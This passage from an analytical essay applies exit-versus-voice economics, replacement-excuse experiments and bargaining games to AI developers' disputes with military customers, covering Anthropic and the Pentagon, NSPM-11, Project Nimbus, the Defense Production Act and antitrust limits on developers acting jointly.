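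Other suppliers may also change their conduct. In the five-week example, leaving would prevent as much harm as staying if it led the new supplier to prevent about 13% of the harm instead of none. This might happen if the departure drew attention to the disputed use and the new supplier's staff then demanded limits. But rivals that see a competitor lose a contract may instead conclude that limits are bad for business.

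Several suppliers leaving in turn can reduce harm even when one leaving alone would not. Suppose that five leave within the three years, and each departure leaves the customer without a system for five weeks. The gaps add up to six months, and total harm falls to 2.375, slightly less than if the first developer had stayed. But each supplier, looking only at its own five weeks, would conclude that leaving was pointless. The Google and OpenAI employees who wrote the joint letter of February 2026 were trying to solve this problem.

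The customer also reacts to a withdrawal. It may drop the disputed use to avoid further embarrassment, or hide it better, as the Pentagon may have done when it exempted Project Maven from public records requests. It may sign up several suppliers so that no single departure can hurt it again. It may also punish the supplier that left, and other suppliers would then have to weigh that risk when deciding whether to leave.

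### Shareholders who can vote and vendors who cannot

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) model replacement more completely, for investors and consumers who object to what a company does. In their model, each firm is either dirty or clean. A dirty firm does harm *h* to the world and can become clean at a cost *c*. Society gains from the change if *h* is greater than *c*. The harm is spread so thinly that no single person notices it, so purely selfish people would do nothing. But some people are socially responsible, meaning they give other people's welfare some weight, between 0 and 1, in their decisions. Everybody knows *h* and *c*.

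Voice in this model is a shareholder vote that binds the firm. Each investor owns a tiny part of many firms, and so bears only a tiny part of the cost of cleaning up any one of them. Broccardo and colleagues give the example of the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 released a toxic substance into the Ohio River, at an estimated cost to society of $350 million, when it could have spent $19 million on incinerating it. If DuPont had paid for incineration, an investor with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have lost about 19 cents, and everyone else would have gained $331 million. Anyone who cared about other people even slightly would have voted for incineration. If most shareholders are like that, voting produces the best outcome for society.

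A large shareholder has a harder choice. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost it $3.8 million. It would have had to give other people's welfare a weight of at least about 0.01 to vote in favour. (The calculation is hypothetical, as there is no evidence that the family had any part in the decision.)

Exit works less well because other people partly offset it. When responsible investors sell their shares in dirty firms, the price falls, which attracts investors who don't care about the harm. Their purchases stop the price from falling further. If 10% of investors sell, the value of a dirty firm falls by only 10% of what it would cost to become clean, so few managers find the change worthwhile. In the model, if a fraction *m* of investors sell, mN − m(1 − m)k firms become clean, where N is the total number of firms and k is larger when cleaning up is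 expensive or when other investors readily buy what the objectors sell. With invented values of N = 100 and k = 50, 5.5 firms become clean if 10% of investors sell, and 37.5 become clean if half sell.

Divestment also requires investors who are willing to give up the more profitable shares. In the model, nobody divests if the harm, multiplied by the weight the most responsible investors give it, is less than three-quarters of the cost of preventing it. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, that weight would have to be at least about 0.04 for any divestment to happen, whereas any weight above zero is enough for a vote. Exit can even do damage, because a determined group may push firms into changes that cost society more than they save.

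The result reverses when most investors are entirely selfish, because they vote against cleaning up and voice achieves nothing. The responsible minority can still sell its shares and, if it cares enough, lead some firms to become clean. Exit therefore does at least as well as voice in this case, though it never reaches the best outcome.

Broccardo and colleagues also think exit is better than voice at informing people and changing their minds, an advantage their equations omit. The press covers a shareholder vote once or twice, but a boycott makes news each time somebody well known joins it. The evidence they review fits this. Divestment from South Africa under apartheid had no measurable effect on the share prices of South African companies. Of 90 consumer boycotts in a classic study, 24 at least partly achieved their aim, and other research suggests that boycotts work mainly by hurting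 a company's reputation rather than its sales.

The case for voice does not apply to an AI developer that sells to an army, because the developer has no vote on what the army does. A shareholder vote binds the company whether or not its managers agree, while a ministry can ignore a vendor's objection. The vote also divides the cost among all the shareholders. A vendor that objects bears the whole cost of losing the contract, which makes it more like the Bronfman family than the investor who stood to lose 19 cents. In the model, everyone also agrees on how large the harm is, but Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about that.

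The developer's shareholders can vote, but their votes bind only the developer. *Exit vs. Voice*, a shorter account of the same work by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, adds that shareholder voice also fails where one person controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook.

The finding about exit applies better to AI developers. Suppliers with fewer objections take the business that a careful one gives up, much as selfish investors buy cheap shares. But the stock market has millions of buyers, while only a few companies make the most capable AI models. If no rival has a comparable product ready, less of what the supplier withdrew is replaced, so leaving has more effect.

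Broccardo and colleagues also expect a boycott by workers to succeed more often than one by consumers, especially where the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace. In the model, workers can make an employer that dominates its labour market change, at no cost to themselves, if enough of them refuse to work for it while it stays dirty. Belfield gives a similar explanation for the success of the 2018 Maven protest.

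When the customer is an elected government, its citizens are in the position closest to that of the shareholders. The model therefore gives some support to the argument that voters rather than vendors should decide how the state uses AI. But two of its conditions are demanding. Citizens or their representatives must vote on the use in question, and Congress had not voted on the uses that Anthropic refused. Most voters must also care at least a little about everyone affected, including people who cannot vote, such as the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded.

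### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists have tested in the laboratory how people behave when they believe that someone else would do the harm anyway. Falk and colleagues gave 124 people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. Those who took the money knew that a healthy young mouse would die by gas, and they had watched a video of the process. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. If even one member of a group took the money, all eight mice died. Nobody knew what the others were choosing. (The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would otherwise all have died, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

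Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. At least one member of every group took it, so all the mice in the group condition died, and the group members who refused gave up €10 without saving any mice.

The less likely participants thought it was that their own choice would be decisive, the more likely they were to take the money. But 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference still refused. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of participants followed a rule against killing, whatever the consequences.

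A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation. When the groups repeated the exercise, their share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In the first round, people had greatly overestimated the chance that their choice would decide the outcome, and some of them learned this.

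In another version, the eight people chose one after another and could see what had happened before their turn. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money too. Among the people who went first, only 43.3% took the money in the first round, but 76.7% did in the second. By then, half of them had tried to protect the donation and learned that someone after them had cancelled it. Only two of the 30 groups donated in either round.

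*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, tested a situation closer to a supplier's. It used markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trades were worth more than the donation they cancelled, but the last ones gave the buyer and seller as little as €0.20 to share. In two versions of the market, each trader could make only a limited number of trades, so a trader who held back reduced the total number of trades. In the third, any trader could make all of them, so holding back didn't reduce the total if others were willing to trade.

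When everyone was replaceable in this way, 83% of participants tried to make the trades with the smallest gains, compared with 16% and 32% in the two limited markets. Groups made up only of people with middling moral views behaved just as badly, so the result didn't depend on a few unscrupulous traders. Traders also became more active after learning that many others had been active in an earlier session.

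The participants rated the trades as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so the excuse changed their behavior but not their standards. By contrast, according to Ziegler and colleagues' summary, the economists Bartling and Özdemir reported in 2023 that people did not use the replacement excuse if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. The two findings are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that such a norm stops people from using the excuse when they face a simple choice, but not in a market where they watch others profit.

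Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tried to resolve the conflict in *Excuse My Behavior* with a survey of 2,414 people in Germany. One question asked them to choose between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey that would emit far less carbon dioxide. For a randomly chosen fifth of the participants, one of the choices had real consequences, either a payment to them or a donation to reduce emissions. Everyone in the relevant groups read the same facts, but some also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. This made them more likely to choose the flight, though a different excuse, that the seat might otherwise stay empty, had a stronger effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the excuse about someone else taking the flight can change behaviour without any new information about whether a replacement exists.

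The laboratory participants were mostly students deciding about a few euros, whereas executives have lawyers, boards and reputations to consider. The experiments also can't show whether a particular claim about replacement is true. In the Bonn groups it was true every time because enough people took the money, and some of them no doubt took it because they expected others to. If each AI company agrees to a use because it expects its rivals to agree, they can all be right about each other even if all of them would have preferred to refuse.

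The experiments also give a reason to distrust a supplier's own estimate of how quickly someone would replace it. A supplier that wants the contract has the same motive as the people who wanted the €10. Its estimate is more convincing if it can name the rival, say when the rival's product would be ready, and explain which of the supplier's limits the rival would drop.

### George the chemist

All of this assumes that a developer should judge its choice by the results. The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned that assumption in his 1973 essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism* with the story of George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George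 says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. In the model, v is positive, w is zero, d is close to zero and s may even be above 1, so refusing the job does more harm than taking it. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that the ease with which utilitarians reach it reveals a fault in their theory. The theory makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. His deepest commitments then count as one more item in the total, to be given up whenever someone else's plans make that useful.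 Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and the convictions they live by.

Someone who judges acts by their outcomes can answer that other people may suffer for George's integrity. The enthusiastic chemist's weapons might kill people whom George's slower work would have spared. This reply is strongest when the harm is large and the prediction is well supported. Williams did not claim that integrity always outweighs outcomes. In the same essay, he described a traveller who can save 19 captives by shooting one, and he thought the traveller should probably do it.

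The colleague's prediction is certain only because Williams wrote it that way. Real suppliers rely on guesses, usually from people with an interest in the answer. The argument would also excuse too much if it were the only test. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues, who quote him, also cite German doctors at Auschwitz who justified selecting prisoners for death by saying that the killing would go on without them.

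The availability of a perfect replacement doesn't give a developer a reason to stay, either. If an equally capable and equally restrained rival would take over immediately, the harm is the same whether the developer stays or leaves. The choice then depends on other things, such as the money and whether the developer is willing to take part. Laura Nolan's reason for leaving Google, that she had the power not to contribute, applies whether or not anyone replaced her.

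It is less clear whether a company can have integrity in Williams's sense. A corporation has no deepest convictions, and its directors owe duties to shareholders whose convictions may differ from their own. But the people who would build the system do have convictions, and a company can reasonably decline work that many of them would find intolerable. It can also rule out certain uses of its products, as many drug makers did with executions, without first estimating how quickly the customer would find another supplier.

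### Replacement in the company cases

Nobody measured the model's quantities in the company cases, but the cases give a rough idea of them. The gap was usually short, and it was zero where the Pentagon kept using what Google and Anthropic had already delivered.

There is less evidence that the replacement suppliers restrained the customer less. Google had placed no known restraints on Maven that its successors could have removed. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose contract was stricter than those that followed, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used the new models for the two purposes Anthropic had ruled out. It is therefore unknown how much restraint was lost in practice.

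The drug makers caused the longest delays, because many of them refused and the states had to keep buying new supplies.

| Withdrawal | Substitute | Delay | Loss of quality | Change in the customer's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven | Microsoft and Amazon; Palantir for the main platform | Alleged by a Maven team member, not measured | Unknown | Programme expanded |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition | NEC, Clearview AI and other specialists | Little or none, as they were already selling | No clear loss; an NEC algorithm was among the most accurate | Federal use grew; local trend unknown |
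| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Reportedly Amazon | Reportedly none, as the data moved first | Army denied any damage | No reported reduction in surveillance |
| Anthropic, the Pentagon (expelled) | OpenAI, xAI and others | No gap; about six months to move 90% of classified work | Disputed, with no published tests | Looser contract terms; effect on use unknown |
| Telenor, Myanmar | M1 Group and Shwe Byain Phyu, which took over the network | None | None known | Interception probably active, but not observed |
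| Drug makers, executions | Compounding pharmacies, other drugs, nitrogen, firing squad | From months to more than 13 years, depending on the state | Slower deaths in some midazolam executions | Executions fell, partly for other reasons, then rose above the 2010 level; more secrecy |

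## Whether a threat or promise to leave is believed

A supplier that objects to what its customer wants to do has to bargain, and usually all it can withhold is its product. The customer then has to judge whether the supplier would actually withhold it.

### The exit, voice and loyalty game

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's theory into a game between a citizen and a government that has deliberately taken away something the citizen values, for example by raising a tax. This fits disputes over military AI better than Hirschman's original theory, in which an organization's decline is accidental.

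The citizen can leave, object, or stay and accept the loss. (The game's name for staying and accepting is "loyalty", but it involves no attachment to the government.) If the citizen objects, the government either returns the benefit or refuses, and after a refusal the citizen chooses between leaving and staying. The disputed benefit is worth 1, and the payoffs depend on three other quantities:

- *E* is what the citizen gets by leaving. Staying and accepting the loss is worth 0, so *E* is negative if leaving would be worse.
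- *L* is what the government gains from keeping the citizen's support. It is always above 0.
- *c* is what objecting costs the citizen, also above 0.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Citizen stays and accepts the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen objects, government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen objects, government refuses, citizen leaves | E − c | 1 |
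| Citizen objects, government refuses, citizen stays | −c | 1 + L |

The solution comes from working backwards from the last choice:

1. After a refusal, the citizen gets E − c by leaving and −c by staying, and so leaves only if E is above 0.
2. The government anticipates this. If E is 0 or less, it expects the citizen to stay, so it gets 1 + L by refusing and only L by giving way, and it refuses. If E is above 0, it gets 1 by refusing, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1.
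3. The citizen objects only if the government would give way and 1 − c is at least as large as E. Otherwise the citizen leaves at once if E is above 0, and accepts the loss if it is not.

The government therefore gives way only if the citizen would really leave (E > 0) and the citizen's support is worth more to it than the disputed benefit (L > 1).

In a dispute over military AI, the developer takes the citizen's role and the army takes the government's. The benefit is a limit on use that the army wants to remove. E is the developer's gain from leaving rather than continuing to supply the army without the limit, counting conscience and reputation as well as revenue. L is what the army would lose by switching to the next best supplier.

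Suppose L is 1.5, E is 0.3 and c is 0.2. The army gives way, because it gets 1.5 by keeping the developer and 1 by losing it. The developer gets 0.8, which is better than leaving. If a rival then improves its model and L falls to 0.6, the army refuses. The developer foresees this and leaves without objecting.

This assumes that the army knows whether the developer would leave. If it is unsure, let *p* be the probability it assigns to the developer leaving after a refusal. The army then gets 1 + (1 − p)L on average by refusing and L by giving way, so it gives way if p is at least 1/L. When L is 4, the army gives way if it thinks the chance of losing the developer is at least one in four. When L is 1.5, the chance has to be at least two in three. When L is below 1, the army refuses even if it is certain the developer would leave.

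A developer that would never leave can still win a concession from an army that is unsure of this, and Clark and colleagues advise people in that position not to reveal that they would stay. An army gains nothing by hiding how much it needs a developer, because a developer that underestimates its own value may leave without trying to negotiate.

Anthropic expected to lose the customer and refused anyway, which suggests that its E was above 0. The Pentagon's motives are harder to infer. It may have thought it could do without Claude, or it may have needed Claude and expected Anthropic to back down.

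In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit. If it depends on a citizen who could leave, it does not take the benefit, and the citizen never has to object. The suppliers with the most leverage may therefore never have a public dispute. The known cases would then mostly involve suppliers with too little leverage, or customers that misjudged how much leverage their suppliers had.

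The game probably overstates how much voice depends on exit, because it treats an objection as equally harmful to the government whether or not the government concedes. In practice, conceding may end a damaging news story, which gives the government a reason to concede even if the supplier would never leave.

### Punishment and rivals

The game also leaves out punishment for leaving. If the customer can impose a loss of *P* on a supplier that leaves, the supplier's payoff from leaving falls from E to E − P. In the example above, a punishment of 0.4 would make leaving worse than accepting the army's terms, so the army could safely refuse. US officials threatened Anthropic with several such punishments at the meeting on 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The customer's threat has to be credible too, because punishing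 a supplier can disrupt the customer's own contractors and lead to years in court. A customer may still punish a supplier to warn others.

L falls as a developer's rivals improve, and a customer worried about losing its supplier may help them improve. Clark and colleagues point out that a government's promises are not credible if it may soon depend less on the people it made them to. A developer that wins a limit while it is indispensable should therefore expect the customer to try to renegotiate it later. In Clark and colleagues' account of democratisation, rulers solve this problem by creating institutions that bind the rulers themselves. For military AI, the nearest equivalent would be a statute.

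The time it takes to leave also matters. In a taxation version of the game, an investor needs one period to move money elsewhere, so a government that raises the tax collects the higher rate once before the investor leaves. If it keeps the tax low, it collects the lower rate in every period. It prefers the low tax only if the weight it puts on the next period, relative to the present one, is at least 1 − (low rate ÷ high rate). With rates of 20% and 30%, that weight must be at least a third. A customer that can keep using a model during a six-month phase-out is in a similar position. If it is at war, it may care far more about those six months than about later years.

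### What makes a threat to leave credible

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats from warnings in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A warning describes what the speaker would want to do anyway, whereas someone who makes a threat would rather not carry it out when the time comes. A developer whose E is above 0 only has to warn its customer, but one whose E is below 0 has to commit itself in advance by making it damaging or impossible to back down.

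Schelling also observed that a threat has to come with an assurance, because the other side gains nothing by complying if it expects to be punished anyway. A developer has to convince an army that it will leave if the army crosses a red line and stay if the army does not. When government lawyers complained that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time, they were saying that they did not believe the assurance.

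Published terms make a threat or promise to leave easier to believe, because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised. But a company can usually rewrite its own terms, as Google did when it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. A private contract can also override them. The Intercept (2024) found that Google's general terms of service did not cover its cloud contract with Israel, although Google had repeatedly claimed that they did.

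A developer that earns little from a customer can more easily afford to leave. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company. But a state can take away more than its own business, as the supply-chain designation showed.

The developer also needs a technical way to stop the service. Microsoft had one, but Anthropic did not on classified networks. Even an off switch achieves little if the customer has time to move its data first, as Unit 8200 reportedly did. An off switch also makes the assurance harder to believe, so a customer that knows about it may insist that the developer remove it.

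The managers who negotiate a contract often benefit from keeping it, so a company may give the decision to people with different incentives. For example, it could bar any change to a red line unless an independent board or trust approves it. This fails if the managers control what the board learns, or if its members lack the security clearances to learn how a customer uses the model.

Staff and investors may also have more leverage than the board. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Their threat met both conditions of the game, since Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI could not have functioned without them. A board that tried to give up a large contract against the wishes of staff and investors could face similar pressure.

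A record of leaving is probably the most convincing evidence, because it shows that the company was willing to accept the consequences. A right to terminate, such as the one OpenAI says it has, shows only that the company could leave. Google's departure from Maven still worried some Pentagon officials eight years later, even though Google had since returned to military work. A record becomes less convincing when the managers who made the decision have gone. Having left before can also lead customers to choose another supplier or demand a contract that makes leaving harder.

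### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump restricted suppliers' ability to leave in a memorandum to national security agencies on 5 June 2026, three months after the designation of Anthropic. Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means". It is unclear from the wording whether the approval condition applies to all of these actions or only to modifying the system.

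The rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, so a promise never to use an off switch might not satisfy it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can always stop it, so on a strict reading the government would need its own copy or an operator other than the developer. The rule does not clearly prevent a supplier from letting a contract expire, and it does not require a supplier to provide its next model.

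Under Section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The provision also covers subcontractors. An agency can terminate a contract for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* calls the provision unusually consequential because it turns broad policy language into a potentially serious contracting remedy.

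Agencies can waive the rule for up to a year at a time if they need a company for national security purposes, such as testing or a critical mission. They must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, observers largely consider the termination rule a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Breaking Defense agrees and notes that the waiver could let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's Mythos model. In the game's terms, L was still high for Mythos after it had fallen for Anthropic's older models.

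It is unclear how far agencies have carried out the memorandum. It gave them until 3 September to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, write a policy on AI in national security systems and issue a classified annex. They had until 3 October to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly adopt models from several vendors. Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, and section 2(c) will affect suppliers mainly through those requirements. The public may never see much of this, since the annex is classified and agencies report waivers only to the White House.

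### Israel's Nimbus contract

Israel reportedly ruled out exit in the original contract. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its security services and military units. An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, republished by The Wire, drew on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract.

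According to those documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or their policies later change. If they suspend service, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The officials who drafted the contract worried that a foreign court, employees or shareholders might push the companies to cut Israel off.

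Another clause reportedly applies when a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company must then pay Israel an amount that indicates the dialling code of the court's country. It would pay 1,000 shekels for an American order (+1) and 3,900 shekels for an Italian one (+39). If even that would break the court's order, the company must pay 100,000 shekels. The payment would give Israel a chance to react to a legal threat that the company could not openly mention.

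Google said it was "false" to suggest it was involved in illegal activity, and Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless, but also said that both companies were "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

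The reported penalties make Google and Amazon's promise to stay credible, because breaking it would be expensive. The two companies reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept such terms. If so, giving up more of their freedom to leave helped them win. The first term lasts seven years, so leaving may become cheaper in about 2028, depending on who can extend the contract.

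### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could force a company to supply the government in the first place. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the answer depends on what the government demands:

- **Priority access to the ordinary product.** The government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. It does this regularly, including for software, and its right to do so is well established.
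- **The same model without the contractual limits.** The law is unclear here. The government could argue that Claude is the same product on different terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the product, and that a company can normally reject an order for something it does not sell. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the Act's wording arguably favours the government.
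- **A model retrained to remove its safeguards.** This looks much more like a new product, so the government's case is weaker. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression, which courts have not settled.

The government has hardly used the broader powers since the Korean War. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

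Before using these powers, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Hegseth would have found this harder to show while he was telling Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The government therefore has the strongest case for compulsion when it has no good substitute, which is also when a supplier's threat to leave would otherwise matter most.

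Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. It was not credible enough, and according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped it by 27 February in favour of the supply-chain designation. No court has therefore decided whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to remove its limits.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its text for a stopgap law, which the president signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). In October the administration was using the Act to fund fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

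A separate bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would limit the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit might not restrain a determined president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### Why governments want guaranteed supply

Governments have a serious reason for these rules. If a supplier disables a system during a battle, soldiers who had nothing to do with the disputed use may die. The White House memorandum says that personnel need "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", and calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut off during a conflict. It also attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations. Buying from several suppliers would reduce the danger of losing one, without forcing any of them to stay.

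A developer can address much of this concern by promising to leave only in an orderly way. It could give six months' notice, keep the service running in the meantime and help the customer move to another supplier, as Amodei offered to do. The promise would make the developer safer to rely on but weaken its threat to leave, because the customer could use the notice period to find a replacement. A developer that wants an army to trust it in combat may therefore have to give up leaving without notice, its most powerful form of exit.

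The concern about combat is a good argument against a sudden shutdown, but a much weaker one for making a company renew its contract or retrain its model. Rozenshtein argues that the underlying problem is that Congress has not set rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if such rules existed.

### Joint commitments among developers

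If all the leading developers refused the same use, the customer's best remaining supplier would be much worse. In the game, this would raise L for each of those developers. A joint commitment could therefore give them leverage that none of them has alone.

Each developer would also have a reason to break it. Suppose that two developers are competing for a contract worth 4, which they split equally if both accept. Each also objects to the disputed use enough to count it as a loss of 3 if either of them makes it possible. One developer's payoffs are then:

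| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses | 0 | −3 |
| Developer accepts | 1 | −1 |

The developer does better by accepting, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both accept and get −1, although both would have preferred to refuse and get 0. Promising each other to refuse would not help unless something made breaking the promise worse for them than keeping it.

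If they objected more strongly and counted the use as a loss of 5, accepting alone would bring −1, so each would prefer to refuse as long as the other did. Each would then only need to trust the other to refuse. The joint letter by Google and OpenAI employees could help here, but it could not remove the temptation to accept in the first situation.

A commitment among several developers can fail if just one defects. By late February 2026, xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. A commitment among companies also cannot cover open models, which anyone can download, and under NSPM-11 agencies are to adapt open-source technology as well as commercial products. A partial commitment can still work if the products outside it are much weaker, but they were not when three companies stepped back from police facial recognition in 2020.

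Competition law also limits what developers can agree. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals not to supply a customer may do so even if their motives are good. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the court rejected a professional body's claim that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

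If developers agreed to refuse to support mass surveillance, a court would probably weigh the agreement's effects rather than condemn it automatically, because they would not be asking for more money, but the outcome would be hard to predict. It is safer for each company to independently decide on the same limit. Companies can also lobby together for a law that binds all of them, which would remove the temptation to defect. A public promise to refuse only if named rivals also refuse is riskier, because a court could see it as an invitation to make an agreement.

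The Defense Production Act offers one way around this problem. It lets the government set up voluntary agreements with industry, and companies that follow one have a defence against competition claims. But the government has to sponsor the agreement, and here it is also the customer whose conduct the developers want to limit.
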